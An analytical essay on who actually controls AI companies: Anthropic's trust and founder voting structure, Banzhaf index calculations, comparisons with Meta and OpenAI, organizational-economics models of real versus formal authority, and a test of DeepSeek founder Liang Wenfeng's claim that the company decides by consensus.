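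Directors chosen by the trust could therefore dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive. They would find it harder to remove him from the board, because he holds one of the seats that the founders control through the general vote. His sister Daniela chairs the board and sits on its nominating and governance committee. KSL explains that she can sit on the committee only because the trust's power makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from the requirement that the committee be independent.

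A right to appoint a majority of the board gives less control while a seat is empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, describes the charter that applied before the IPO. In early October, the trust had filled only three of the four seats that would give it a majority, so its appointees made up half of a six-person board. Amodei, the chief executive, could break a tie, so he and the two other directors whom the trust had not appointed could have outvoted the trust's three appointees until the seat was filled. Tracing votes therefore requires counting the directors in office as well as the seats.

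A majority of the general vote is not enough to change the charter. Under Delaware law, the board normally has to propose the change before shareholders vote on it, and a class of shareholders generally gets a separate vote on a change that would damage its special rights. The founders therefore need the support of a board on which the trust's appointees may outnumber them. loops found that the earlier charter also required the trust's consent before anyone could convert its special stock into ordinary shares.

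Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from a close reading of the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. If he is right, the employees' Class E stock is far more important than the phrase "limited matters" suggests, and the people who could overrule the trust work for the company it is meant to oversee. A later section discusses whether the trust would use its powers against the executives.

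### What 49.9% of the votes is worth

The public and the founders have almost the same number of general votes at Anthropic, but their power is far from equal. A voting power index accounts for this difference by measuring how often a voter can change the result.

The best-known measure of voting power is the Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, who argued in 1965 that weighted voting could leave some voters with votes that never mattered. The index is based on every way the voters could split between yes and no. A voter is critical in a split if changing her vote alone would change the result. Her index is the number of splits in which she is critical, divided by the sum of those numbers for all voters.

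If Founder LLC is treated as one voter with 50.1% of the votes, the Class A holders as another with 49.9%, and a proposal needs more than half, the result changes whenever Founder LLC changes its vote and never when the Class A holders change theirs. Founder LLC therefore has an index of 1, and the Class A holders have an index of 0. Their index would still be 0 if they were counted as thousands of separate voters, or if they all voted the same way. The S-1 warns them that they generally cannot affect the result "regardless of how they vote".

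Inside Founder LLC, a founder is critical when exactly three of the other six support a proposal, because that founder then casts the deciding fourth vote. The other six can vote in 64 ways, and exactly three vote yes in 20 of them, so each founder is critical 31% of the time. Because all seven are in the same position, each has an index of one-seventh, or about 14%. For comparison, The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* put Dario Amodei's economic stake at about 2%.

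The rule for disagreements gives the public some power, but only when an even number of founders remain. If one of the seven founders leaves, a majority still takes four votes, but the remaining six can split three against three, and then the Class A holders decide. If we treat the Class A holders as a single voter, this is the same as having seven voters of whom any four can win, so the public takes over the power of the founder who left. The table continues the calculation, assuming that every remaining founder votes yes or no and that a majority of them decides.

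| Founders remaining | Founders needed to decide | Index of each founder | Index of Class A holders together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 1/7 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 1/7 | 1/7 |
| 5 | 3 | 1/5 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| 3 | 2 | 1/3 | 0 |

The public holds 49.9% of the votes in every row. With three founders left, two people could decide any general vote at one of the world's most valuable companies.

These figures depend on the index's assumption that every voter decides independently and is as likely to vote yes as no. In practice, founders talk to each other, and two of these seven, the Amodeis, are siblings. If the Amodeis always voted alike, they would have a joint index of one-third, compared with two-sevenths (29%) if they voted separately, and the other five would have about 13% each. The founders also own Class A shares, so "the public" in the table includes them. The zeros are more reliable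 than the fractions because they do not depend on how anyone tends to vote.

The same method shows how much less power a veto gives than control. If DeepSeek had three independent shareholders, Liang with 34% and two others with 33% each, Liang would need one of the others to change the articles of association. The other two could not change them without him, because together they would have only 66%. His index would be 60%, and theirs would be 20% each. For an ordinary decision, any two of the three could win, so each would have an index of one-third. On the November figures, Liang's actual index is 100% for both kinds of decision.

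### Meta, SpaceX and OpenAI

Founders of American technology companies often keep control by owning shares with extra votes. Weinberg and Pau reported in The Information in August 2026 that Mark Zuckerberg had more than 50% of the votes at Meta with less than 15% of the shares. This is possible because his Class B shares carry ten votes each, while the public's Class A shares carry one. If one person holds all the ten-vote shares, he needs only one-eleventh of the company's total shares, about 9.1%, to have half the votes.

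Weinberg and Pau report that SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, has also given Elon Musk supervoting shares. At such companies, a founder who sells enough supervoting shares loses his majority. Anthropic's Class F share doesn't tie votes to ownership, so the founders can sell stock without losing general votes. However, Zuckerberg's majority lets him elect Meta's whole board, while the Anthropic founders' majority lets them elect only three of seven directors.

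Dual-class listings, in which a company goes public with more than one class of shares, have become much more common. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 41% of all US IPOs in 2025 had more than one class, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Among technology companies, 15 of 31 did. In Ritter's figures, which go back to 1980, technology companies with more than one class outperformed similar stocks by roughly 19 percentage points in the three years after listing, while those with a single class underperformed by 2.4 points. Investors may accept weak voting rights only from companies they already expect to do well, so the difference does not show that founder control improves performance.

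OpenAI, by contrast, has given control of its board to a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation owns about 26% of the company's equity, but its control comes from a separate Class N share. (At Anthropic, Class N is the nonvoting stock.) Bracy (2026) emphasizes in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell its entire 26% and still control the board.

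In describing its structure, OpenAI says the Foundation has the right to appoint every director. Bracy, who campaigns for stricter oversight of the company, says a little more cautiously that the Foundation has "almost complete control" over who sits on the board. The difference could matter in a dispute, and only the charter can settle which description is correct. Bracy also says the Foundation has sole authority over "safety and security decisions", a phrase the charter does not define.

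| Company | Who has control | Economic stake | Formal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng | About 67% | At least 67% of the votes, perhaps 85% or more |
| Anthropic | Seven co-founders | Roughly 10% together | Just over half of the general vote, which fills three of seven board seats |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Four of seven board seats |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Under 15% | Over 50% of the votes |
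| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | About 26% | Appointment of the board |

The size of a stake doesn't show how much power its holder has at these companies. The OpenAI Foundation has more power than its 26% stake suggests, and Anthropic's trust has power without holding any stake. Neither has shareholders of its own, so tracing control further means identifying who chooses the people who run them. Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors. At OpenAI, the people who appoint the Foundation's board have indirect power over every appointment at the company.

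### What votes cannot show

Some of the rules that determine how people vote are in contracts rather than charters. loops noticed that Anthropic's earlier charter referred to a voting agreement to which the trust seemed to be a party. In October, neither this agreement nor the trust's founding agreement was public, and the voting agreement could have obliged the trust to choose directors in a particular way. DeepSeek's partnership agreements raise the same problem. Public filings give the best available answer about who holds the votes, but a private contract can make that answer wrong.

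Voting rights also don't cover how to allocate computing power or when to release a model, and even Anthropic's trust has no authority over either. Popular AI notes that the S-1 expressly denies the trustees any power over daily management or strategy, so their influence depends mainly on the directors they pick and the advice they give.

Sam Altman's return to OpenAI showed that people without votes can defeat those who have them, an outcome that a table of voting rights would not have predicted. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recalls that Altman returned after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had removed him then left.

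Liang holds enough votes that no shareholder can stop him. His claim that he cannot push anything through without consensus could still be true, but any constraint would have to come from people who have no votes to use against him, such as researchers who might leave or a government that can withhold permission.

Suppliers may also have influence over Anthropic. Several companies that bought its non-voting shares also sell it chips or computing capacity. Zinner points out that their contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. He adds that having these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

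## Finding who has control without the votes

People without votes can control a decision if those who hold the votes know too little to choose differently. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents a mathematical model of how this happens. We can't learn from the model who decides at any particular company, but we can learn which facts to look for, such as who has information and how much time the boss has. These are easier to establish than anyone's private wishes.

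### How a boss loses decisions she has the right to make

In the model, a boss has formal authority, and a subordinate looks for projects and proposes one. Suppose they are the chief executive and head of research at an AI company, choosing the next big training run. There are at least three candidates, which look identical at first. Some would turn out so badly that neither person would choose among them at random.

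Both then investigate. To keep the mathematics simple, Aghion and Tirole assume that an investigation reveals either everything or nothing. The boss becomes informed with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e. There are three possible outcomes:

1. If the boss is informed, she picks her favorite project, whatever the subordinate proposes.
2. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his own favorite. The boss approves it, because she expects to gain something from it and can't identify a better one.
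3. If neither is informed, they do nothing.

In the second case the subordinate has real authority. The expected payoffs are:

Boss: EB + (1 − E)eαB − G(E)

Subordinate: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g(e)

- B is the boss's profit from her favorite project.
- b is the subordinate's private benefit from his favorite, such as experience that helps his career.
- α is the fraction of B that the boss can expect if the subordinate's favorite goes ahead.
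- β is the fraction of b that the subordinate can expect if the boss's favorite goes ahead.
- G(E) and g(e) are what the investigations cost the boss and the subordinate in time and effort. Each extra bit of effort costs more than the last.

Both α and β are above 0 and at most 1, and higher values mean the two people's interests are closer. The boss gets B when she is informed, and αB when only the subordinate is. The subordinate gets his full benefit only when she is uninformed, so the more she investigates, the less reason he has to investigate.

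The subordinate increases his effort until the expected gain from a little more, (1 − E)b, equals the added burden, which is the slope of g(e). If g(e) = be²/2, the slope is b × e, so e = 1 − E. His proposal decides the matter when he is informed and his superior is not, which has probability (1 − E)e, or (1 − E)². The last column of the table assumes α = 0.9.

| Boss informed (E) | Subordinate informed (e) | Subordinate's proposal decides | Neither informed | Boss's expected profit before the cost of her effort |
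|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.776B |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.725B |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.836B |

The subordinate's proposal determines the outcome 64% of the time in the first row and 4% in the last. The boss has the same formal rights in both, so the difference would not appear in a charter or list of shareholders.

The boss earns less when she is informed half the time than when she is informed a fifth of the time, even before counting the cost of her effort. She loses more by interfering and discouraging the subordinate than she gains from knowing more. A chief executive who leaves researchers alone may therefore be doing what is best for herself, so we can't infer that anything prevents her from interfering.

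The boss also chooses how much to investigate, based on how far she trusts the subordinate's taste. Suppose her effort reduces her payoff by 0.7BE². If α is 0.9, she settles on E = 0.2 and his proposal decides 64% of the time. If α is 0.6, she settles on E = 0.5 and his proposal decides 25% of the time. Staff therefore have the most real authority when the boss expects to like their choices, which is also when that authority constrains her least.

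A boss approves proposals blindly only because she prefers the subordinate's favorite to doing nothing. That preference is plausible for an experiment but less so for the release of a model that might be dangerous. Aghion and Tirole note that if some proposals could hurt the boss, she can use her formal authority to demand evidence against the worst outcomes before approving any. So a chief executive who approves experiments without checking them may still control releases.

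"Formal and Real Authority in Organizations" also considers which decisions a boss would formally hand over to recruit a subordinate. Keeping a decision is worth B(1 − α) to her, and having it is worth b(1 − β) to him. (These values apply only when both are informed, since otherwise it makes no difference who has the right to decide.) She keeps the decisions for which the first value is large relative to the second, and gives up more of them when he is harder to attract. Researchers usually care a lot about which experiments they run, and a poor choice does the company little harm, so it gives up little by letting them choose. They usually care less about the terms of a funding round, where a poor choice can do the company serious harm. Researchers' freedom to choose their own experiments is therefore weak evidence that they have a say over money.

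### What gives subordinates more control

An overloaded boss loses control because she can't investigate everything. The boss with α = 0.6 might have four such subordinates, with the burden of her effort depending on the total. If she divides her attention evenly among them, the chance that she is informed about any one subordinate's project falls from 50% to 8%, and the chance that his proposal determines the decision rises from 25% to 85%.

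Aghion and Tirole find that a company does best when the boss is somewhat overloaded. Employees work harder on their ideas when they expect her to be too busy to overrule them, and her workload is more convincing than a promise not to interfere. But a boss with many subordinates may instead give all her attention to a few and ignore the rest. DeepSeek's apparent lack of hierarchy is therefore ambiguous. Liang may have too many people to follow any of them closely, or he may closely follow the three or four projects that matter.

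Urgency has a similar effect. In another version of the model, the boss can keep checking a proposal, but each day of checking delays the product and uses up part of its commercial life. The shorter that life is, the less she checks, and if it is short enough, she approves at once. Directors who first see an annual report when they have to sign it are in this position. A subordinate may therefore gain by waiting to propose a project the boss would dislike, so the boss has reason to be suspicious of late proposals.

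A boss can also build a reputation for intervening only when it matters. She lets subordinates have their way on small questions, even when she knows of an option she prefers, because overruling them would discourage future proposals. She still overrules them on large questions. We would therefore expect staff under such a boss to have a long record of winning small arguments.

Having several superiors can help or hurt a subordinate. If they share the profits, each may leave the checking to the others. But if a little checking is easy for each of them and more is very hard, adding superiors increases the total amount of checking. If they want different things, one of them is more likely to veto his proposal, although he may also be able to play them off against each other. Anthropic's chief executive answers to a board chosen partly by the trust and partly by the founders, and we can't tell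 from the number of his supervisors whether this arrangement makes him weaker or stronger.

A subordinate tends to have more real authority when his results can be measured well. If the boss can pay him for profit, he works harder to find good projects, and she has less reason to check his choices. Aghion and Tirole cite General Electric in the 1980s, where the head office ran mature businesses mainly through budgets and bonuses but was closely involved in aerospace and medical equipment, whose results were harder to judge. The results of AI research are probably hard to judge too, so we should expect executives to follow it closely.

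Finally, subordinates can limit what the boss knows, and the best-informed can have the strongest reasons to do so. Suppose the head of research has early information that would make his boss's investigation easier. In the model, he shares it only if β is greater than e. In the first row of the table he is informed 80% of the time, so he would share it only if he expected her choice to give him more than 80% of the benefit he would get from his own choice.

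### Authority on loan

A boss who wants more initiative from her staff would like to promise not to overrule them, but she can take the promise back. Aghion and Tirole allow for contracts or charters that give a subordinate an irrevocable right to decide. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, argue that no such right exists inside a company, because the boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision. In their view, she can only lend authority, by making a promise that she keeps as long as it serves her interests.

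In its simplest form, the condition for keeping the promise is

T ≤ D/r

where T is what the boss would gain today by overruling the subordinate, D is what she gains in each later period from his continued trust, and r is the interest rate per period. D/r is the present value of receiving D in every period from the next one onward. The condition assumes that once she breaks her word, nobody believes her again.

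Suppose a chief executive has promised researchers that they may choose their own projects, and the extra initiative they show in return is worth $1 million a year to her. One year she could gain $6 million by moving them all to a product. If she discounts the future at 10% a year, the initiative she would lose by breaking the promise is worth $10 million, so she keeps it. If she is less patient and discounts the future at 25%, that initiative is worth only $4 million, so she breaks the promise. If she could gain $50 million from the product, she would break it at either rate.

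Lent authority is therefore most likely to fail on the decisions that matter most. It also weakens if the boss needs money quickly or expects to leave soon, or if staff can no longer respond to a broken promise, for instance because they would forfeit their stock options by leaving. If AI systems took over much of the research, the staff's initiative would be worth less to executives, who might stop keeping promises they now keep, even if no rule had changed.

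Baker and colleagues compare settings in which the boss has different information, and find that what she knows also affects whether informal authority can work at all. She is less tempted to reject a proposal if she can't tell how much it will hurt her. If she knows before deciding, she has to resist that temptation every time.

This theory suggests testing a promise of autonomy by looking for a time when the person who made it stood to gain by breaking it. If a chief executive let a team continue its own work while the company was losing customers to a rival's new product, that is stronger evidence that the promise is reliable than ten years in which the chief executive had no reason to break it.

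### How researchers measure executive power

Researchers who compare hundreds of companies can't sit in on their meetings, so they look for visible signs of power. In 1992 the management scholar Sydney Finkelstein proposed four sources of power. Structural power comes from formal rank, and ownership power comes from shares or a link to the founder. Expert power comes from experience with the problems the company faces, and prestige power comes from status outside the company, such as seats on other boards. *Top Management Team Power in China* (Ke, Mao and colleagues, 2019) reports that he tested measures of all four on 1,763 top managers at 102 American companies.

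Ke and colleagues proposed a single measure to combine these sources: the order in which Chinese annual reports list a company's executives. The order is usually not alphabetical, and directors and executives told the researchers informally that it follows power. The study covered 2,553 publicly traded companies between 2005 and 2013 and excluded chief executives and board chairs. Seventeen indicators, based on Finkelstein's four sources and on political connections, seniority and gender, together explained 49.5% of the variation in executives' positions on the lists. The structural indicators alone explained 44.6%.

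Some of that fit is automatic, because companies have to list directors first and the researchers counted a board seat as a sign of structural power. Among executives who were not directors, the indicators explained only 22.5% of the variation. The lists still show that a job title can be a poor guide to power. With the chair and chief executive left out, the chief financial officer was listed first at about 20% of companies and fifth or lower at more than 27%.

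Finkelstein's four sources of power describe a person's general standing, but control usually concerns particular decisions. An engineer who schedules the computing cluster might score low on all four and still decide which experiments run this month. The name lists also exist only for publicly traded companies, so they can't be used to study DeepSeek.

Another approach is to look for the effects of power. Adams, Almeida and Ferreira (2005), in *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance*, reasoned that executives who decide as a group have to compromise, which averages out their best and worst individual judgments. A company whose chief executive decides alone should therefore have more extreme results, both good and bad. They studied 336 large American companies from 1992 to 1999, using three signs of power: whether the chief executive was a founder, whether he was the only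 executive on the board, and whether he held the top titles himself instead of sharing them with a separate chair or president.

The prediction largely held. Average monthly stock returns, adjusted for the market, varied more across the fifth of companies with the most powerful chief executives (a standard deviation of 1.4%) than across the fifth with the least powerful (0.7%). After controlling for size, age, industry and other factors, companies with a founder in charge had larger unexplained monthly stock movements, by nearly a fifth of the average. The effect of the chief executive being the only executive on the board was smaller, and the effect of holding several titles was not statistically significant.

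Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they measured mostly structural power. At Anthropic, Dario Amodei has only one of their three signs of power, being a founder, because his sister Daniela also sits on the board and chairs it. Whether that makes him less powerful depends on how often they disagree, which the measure can't capture.

*The CEO Pay Slice* (Bebchuk, Cremers and Peyer, 2010) uses pay to study who has control. The pay slice is the chief executive's share of the total pay of a company's top five executives, so equal pay would make it 20%. Across 2,015 American companies between 1993 and 2004, it averaged 35%. Being board chair and being the only executive on the board together explained 0.9% of the variation, so the pay slice isn't mainly a measure of formal position.

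Companies with a higher pay slice tended to have lower market value relative to their assets, and investors reacted worse to their acquisitions. Their chief executives were less likely to lose their jobs after poor results and more likely to receive options priced at the month's lowest share price. These patterns suggest that some chief executives used their power to raise their own pay. But Bebchuk and colleagues caution that a high pay slice may be right for a company whose chief executive contributes unusually much. The measure also works badly for founders whose wealth is in shares they already own, since a founder who took a salary of a dollar would look almost powerless.

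Founder-led companies had a higher market value relative to their assets in the study by Adams and colleagues, whereas companies with a high pay slice had a lower one. Being a founder and taking a large share of the pay are probably different kinds of power, so averaging them into one score would be a mistake.

Company performance is also a weak guide to who decides. According to Board Agenda (2021), a study by Arturo Bris and Maryam Zargari found that chief executives explain only about 2% of the variability in stock returns. This is compatible with the finding about powerful chief executives, because someone can make every decision in a company whose share price depends mostly on its industry and the wider economy.

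Asking about specific decisions is often more informative. Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2012), in *The Organization of Firms Across Countries*, collected data from almost 4,000 companies in 12 countries on how much say local plant managers had over investment, hiring, production and sales. Managers in the United States and northern Europe had the most autonomy, and those in southern Europe and Asia had the least. Even within the same country, companies delegated more if they were based in regions where people trust each other more. Multinationals also seem to delegate abroad much as they do at home, so a Swedish company's plant in California would typically have more autonomy than a French company's plant there.

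DeepSeek's nationality is only weak evidence that it is centralized. *Recent Advances in the Empirics of Organizational Economics* (2010), an earlier survey by the same economists, found that decentralization varies especially within countries. Plants also differ from AI laboratories, where the most important decisions may concern a single shared cluster that no local manager controls.

The easiest method is to ask insiders who has influence. Saylor Academy's textbook chapter *Power and Politics* describes a study by Gerald Salancik and Jeffrey Pfeffer of a company with 21 department managers. They asked ten of the managers to rank all 21 by influence, and the managers did so without difficulty. The ten agreed almost entirely on the top five and the bottom five, and the slight differences came from people ranking themselves higher than others did. However, the rankings measure reputation,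 and colleagues may all be wrong about what someone could do in a serious conflict.

Managers below the chief executive normally have some influence. *Power Relationships Among Top Managers* (2006) surveyed managers at 51 hospitals and found that the chief executive was almost always the most powerful member of the top team, but that at every hospital at least one other member had some power. Finding that a founder's deputies have some influence is therefore almost no evidence that he is unusually constrained, and we would need to know whether they can stop him.

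### A checklist for an AI company

The five questions below apply these ideas to an AI company and are best answered separately for each major decision. Outsiders will rarely get all the records, but interviews with people who have seen them can fill some of the gaps.

| Question | Records that would help |
|---|---|
| Who allocates computing power? | Requests and approvals for the largest training runs, and the amount a team may use without asking |
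| Who sees results first? | Access logs for test results, and successive drafts of the summaries |
| Who attends which meetings? | Invitations, agendas and minutes, including items that someone removed |
| Who can leave and take others along? | Past departures and who followed, dates when staff receive their shares, and limits on hiring by rivals |
| Who supplies the money and chips? | Contract conditions, renewal dates and the time needed to find another supplier |

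A first step in finding who controls computing power is to compare what teams requested with what they received. But a research lead who gets everything she asks for may be requesting only what she expects executives to approve. Aghion and Tirole see a similar problem in counting overruled proposals. The amount a team can use without permission is more informative. At DeepSeek, where Liang says managers take over once an idea shows promise, it is important to know how small a project has to be to escape their attention. It also helps to know who can stop a run that is already under way, because a team that can start an experiment but can't prevent others from stopping it doesn't fully control its computing power.

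The order in which people see results matters at every level of a company. Executives report to the board, just as researchers report to executives. Suppose a safety team finishes testing a model on Monday, the chief executive reads the full results on Tuesday, and the directors receive a two-page summary on Thursday evening before a Friday launch. The directors may have the right to stop the launch, but they have no time to learn whether they should. Comparing the summary with the full results would show what the summary left out. The chief executive has less control over what directors know if they can question the testers directly.

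Attendance shows who could have been informed, not who decided. A founder who sits in on team meetings, as Liang reportedly does, may learn enough to overrule people even if he hardly speaks. He may also hear objections that would otherwise never reach him. Comparing decisions made in his presence with those made in his absence can help show whether he controls them. If teams regularly reopen their decisions when he comes back, they were probably waiting for his approval. Researchers can also check whether the real decision came before the meeting, for example because someone had already booked the chips or told a customer the launch date.

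The power employees gain by threatening to leave depends on who would follow them and how hard the group would be to replace. One researcher's resignation may barely affect a company, while the loss of a whole team could end a project. If staff would leave with the chief executive, their threat protects him from the board instead of constraining him, as OpenAI's staff letter did in November 2023. It therefore matters whom staff would follow and over what issue, because people who would resign over the dismissal of a popular leader may not resign over a weaker safety policy.

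Suppliers of money and chips have influence to the extent that the company can't replace them in time. A chip supplier with a year-long waiting list has more influence than one with three eager competitors. However, a supplier that depends on the company for much of its revenue will hesitate to use that influence. A change of plan just before a payment or renewal date is worth investigating, especially if executives recently argued for the opposite.

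Aghion and Tirole suggest two further checks. One is to see who benefits from decisions. If a company keeps choosing projects that its engineers enjoy and its executives find dull, the engineers probably have some control. The other is to see whom people try to win over. Sales staff who need a feature and researchers who need chips have good reason to find out who can provide them, and they are unlikely to spend much effort on someone who can't.

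An interviewer can combine these checks by separately asking employees from different teams whom they would have to persuade to get a thousand more chips next month. If they all name the head of research, who has no seat on the board, she probably has real authority over computing power. The interviewer can then ask what happened the last time she and the chief executive wanted the same chips.

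## Testing the claim that a company runs by consensus

Liang Wenfeng claims that DeepSeek makes its major strategic, technical and business decisions by consensus, but in *梁文锋四小时投资者交流会实录全文* he gives no example of a proposal that he dropped for lack of it. The claim is also hard to test because people use "consensus" for at least three ways of deciding, and in one of them staff cannot stop the boss.

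### Three ways of deciding that people call consensus

Under unanimity, every member has a veto, so proposals become much harder to pass as a group grows. Suppose each of 100 researchers has a 5% chance of opposing a typical big decision, independently of the others. The chance that nobody opposes it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Even if each researcher has only a 1% chance of opposing it, the chance of unanimity is about 37%. Colleagues influence one another, so they agree more often than this, but a company with over 100 researchers probably doesn't wait for all of them to say yes.

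In 2007, the French sociologist Philippe Urfalino described a more common procedure, which he called decision by "apparent consensus". After some discussion, someone proposes a conclusion that seems to reflect it. If nobody objects, the proposal stands without a vote. Members who dislike it may keep quiet because the discussion partly persuaded them, or because they are afraid. They still have some power, since anyone willing to object aloud can at least reopen the discussion.

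A leader may also consult everyone and then make the decision herself. She may listen carefully and often change her mind, but a proposal passes when she approves it, even if most of her staff still dislike it.

| Way of deciding | When a proposal passes | What one opponent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Everyone says yes | Block it by withholding agreement |
| Apparent consensus | Someone states a conclusion and nobody objects | Delay it, and perhaps stop it, by objecting aloud |
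| Consultation | The leader decides, after listening | Try to change the leader's mind |

A visitor to an ordinary meeting couldn't tell these arrangements apart, because in each one people talk and then the founder sums up. The difference appears only when someone disagrees, and it may not appear even then if the consensus is only apparent.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter's threshold model, published in 1978, helps explain why a meeting can end in apparent consensus when many people disagree. Suppose 30 of 100 researchers oppose a plan. The boldest will object whatever the others do, the next will object once one person has, the next once two have, and so on, until all 30 have objected. Now suppose the boldest researcher has left the company. The other 29 dislike the plan as much as before, but none of them will go first, so nobody objects. A founder who sincerely tried to judge opinion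 from the meeting would conclude that his staff agreed with him.

### Five questions to ask

1. Who sets the agenda?
2. Who declares that consensus exists?
3. What happens if people can't agree?
4. Can a dissenter block a proposal?
5. Has the leader ever lost?

One person can declare consensus without controlling the decision. At the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, the chair of a working group judges whether it has reached "rough consensus". The group must have dealt with the objections, though not everyone has to agree. A participant who thinks the chair misjudged this can appeal to people outside the group. When a founder declares consensus among his own employees, they usually have nobody to appeal to.

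What happens if people can't agree matters most when the founder and staff want different things. If the founder decides whenever they can't agree, staff know he will get his way and may as well give in early. If nothing changes without agreement, staff can block changes they dislike but can't force one the founder opposes, so a founder who is happy with the way things are gives up nothing by requiring consensus.

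A founder who hears a good argument and changes his mind has not lost the disagreement, because he now wants what his staff want. Anyone asking whether the leader has ever lost can easily mistake this kind of persuasion for defeat.

### Who shapes DeepSeek's research

The best evidence that junior staff influence DeepSeek is multi-head latent attention. Attention is the part of a language model that relates each word to the others, and this version used 5% to 13% as much memory as the usual design. In *Deepseek: The Quiet Giant Leading China's AI Race*, ChinaTalk's translation of a July 2024 interview, Liang confirms that the idea came from a young researcher. The researcher had been reviewing how attention designs had evolved and thought of trying an alternative. DeepSeek then formed a team, which spent months making it work.

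KrASIA, which translates reporting by 36Kr, also tells this story, but it relies on Liang's interview, so the two accounts count as one observation. They show that a junior employee can start something important, but not that Liang needed anyone's consent, since he presumably liked the idea. KrASIA adds that once Liang considers a technical proposal promising, its backers get essentially unlimited computing power. If so, an idea becomes a large project because he favors it, which sounds more like consultation than consensus. It would be much better evidence of consensus if an idea he disliked got the computing power anyway, or if nobody would join a project he loved.

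DeepSeek's researchers seem to have the most freedom where their choices cost the company the least money. Liang compares work on continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after its training, to drawing lots for a prize. Anyone may try, because the work takes ideas and hardly any chips. He describes a top-down division of labor for preparing a model for release, which takes a lot of chips. Aghion and Tirole's model predicts that even a boss with complete control might allow this much freedom.

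Liang also sets firm limits on the company's research. In 2024 he said that people inside DeepSeek did not agree on a roadmap to AGI, and he named multimodality (handling images and sound as well as text) as one of three bets. By May 2026 he had a definite sequence: agents, then continual learning, then models that develop their own successors, and finally robots. Multimodality had become a component, and he said DeepSeek would not work on video generation or, for now, on world models, which simulate how an environment behaves.

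Liang calls this the company's judgment, and it may be, since a hundred researchers can come to agree on a lot in two years. But whoever decides which subjects to leave out sets the agenda, and he does not explain who did. It would help to know whether a researcher who wanted to build a video model could get chips for it during the half of her time that nobody assigns.

Liang also told investors that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labeling data, which means preparing examples for models to learn from. The work is often tedious, and many companies pay contractors to do it. This remark is just as ambiguous as the previous one. The researchers may have volunteered because they saw that the work mattered, which would show an unusually strong shared purpose, or Liang may have assigned them to it, which would show that he can direct even the people he most fears losing.

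### Two levels and no deputy

*DeepSeek Before V4* (2026), an English summary of an article from about March of that year, describes a research team with only two levels, Liang and everyone else. Liang has no second-in-command and attends every team's meetings. Of the 172 researchers who contributed to three generations of models, more than 70% were under 30. Before 2025, DeepSeek rarely hired experienced people, and a headhunter told 36Kr that it often rejected applicants with more than eight years' experience.

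This arrangement makes open disagreement harder. A deputy with her own reputation and following can tell a founder he is wrong, and rally others if he doesn't listen. A 25-year-old in her first job can disagree too, but she has less standing, and her boss is one of the most admired people in her field. Since Liang hears every team, he is also better placed than anyone to announce what the company as a whole thinks.

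Some evidence does favor consensus. With only two levels, no middle manager can stop a new graduate's objection from reaching Liang. Most weekly meetings are open to members of other teams, so his colleagues can compare his account of what the group thinks with their own impressions. The summary likens his role to that of an academic adviser, but this tells us little because some advisers treat their students as colleagues and others dictate to them. Overall, the two levels seem somewhat more likely in a company where the founder consults and then decides than in one run by consensus, mainly because nobody below him has an independent position from which to refuse.

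Liang himself told investors that the arrangement could not last. He expected DeepSeek to have separate departments, some with a fairly strict hierarchy and others still loose and flat. He said he was already making the change, because without it many things could not move forward. DeepSeek's research and engineering staff grew from 212 in early December 2025 to 270 by the time it released its V4 model the following spring, according to DigitalToday, a Korean technology news site.

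This remark may be the best support for his claim in the transcript. If projects stalled for lack of agreement, then agreement was necessary, and a founder who builds a hierarchy to get around the problem is removing a constraint. But projects may also have stalled for a more ordinary reason, such as nobody knowing whose job they were. What the new department heads do next should help to distinguish these explanations. If they push through projects that researchers had openly resisted, consensus was probably a real constraint, but if they mostly sort out who does what, DeepSeek was probably just disorganized.

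### Who decided to take outside money, and who paused the next round

DeepSeek's decision to accept outside investors was a major change of course. When Liang briefly met investors in 2023, he proposed a cap on their returns, and none invested. In July 2024 he said the company had no plans to raise money in the short term, and that its problem was the ban on exports of advanced chips, not money. By early 2026, two Chinese competitors, Zhipu and MiniMax, had gone public and their share prices were rising. DeepSeek had no valuation, so its employees were asking what their options were worth. *DeepSeek Before V4* reports that Liang had recently begun trying to establish a valuation. The first outside funding round closed in June.

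The order of events suggests that the staff influenced Liang. A funding round puts a price on employees' options, which helps keep the team together, his overriding concern. A few important people had already left, including Guo Daya, a core author of DeepSeek's R1 model. But DigitalToday reports that only two of R1's 18 key contributors had left by the release of V4.

Liang also wanted money to buy chips. He said he would gladly spend all of it on chips within six months if he could find enough at a reasonable price, and he blamed DeepSeek's whole gap with American companies on computing resources. So he might have raised the money even if every researcher had been content.

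Even if pressure from staff was decisive, it did not work through consensus. Withholding agreement can block a change, but these employees wanted a change that the founder had long done without. Their influence came from being able to leave, and there is no sign that it extended to the terms of the deal, which left Liang in control of the votes.

The July pause is more revealing because it came within days of the leak and apparently stemmed partly from Liang's frustration over it. DeepSeek was seeking at least 10 billion yuan more, at a valuation of at least 480 billion yuan before the new money. Fan and Li report that DeepSeek verbally told some would-be investors that they would not be signing agreements in the coming days as expected. ChinaTalk adds that Liang was reportedly so furious that he also delayed plans for a stock market listing.

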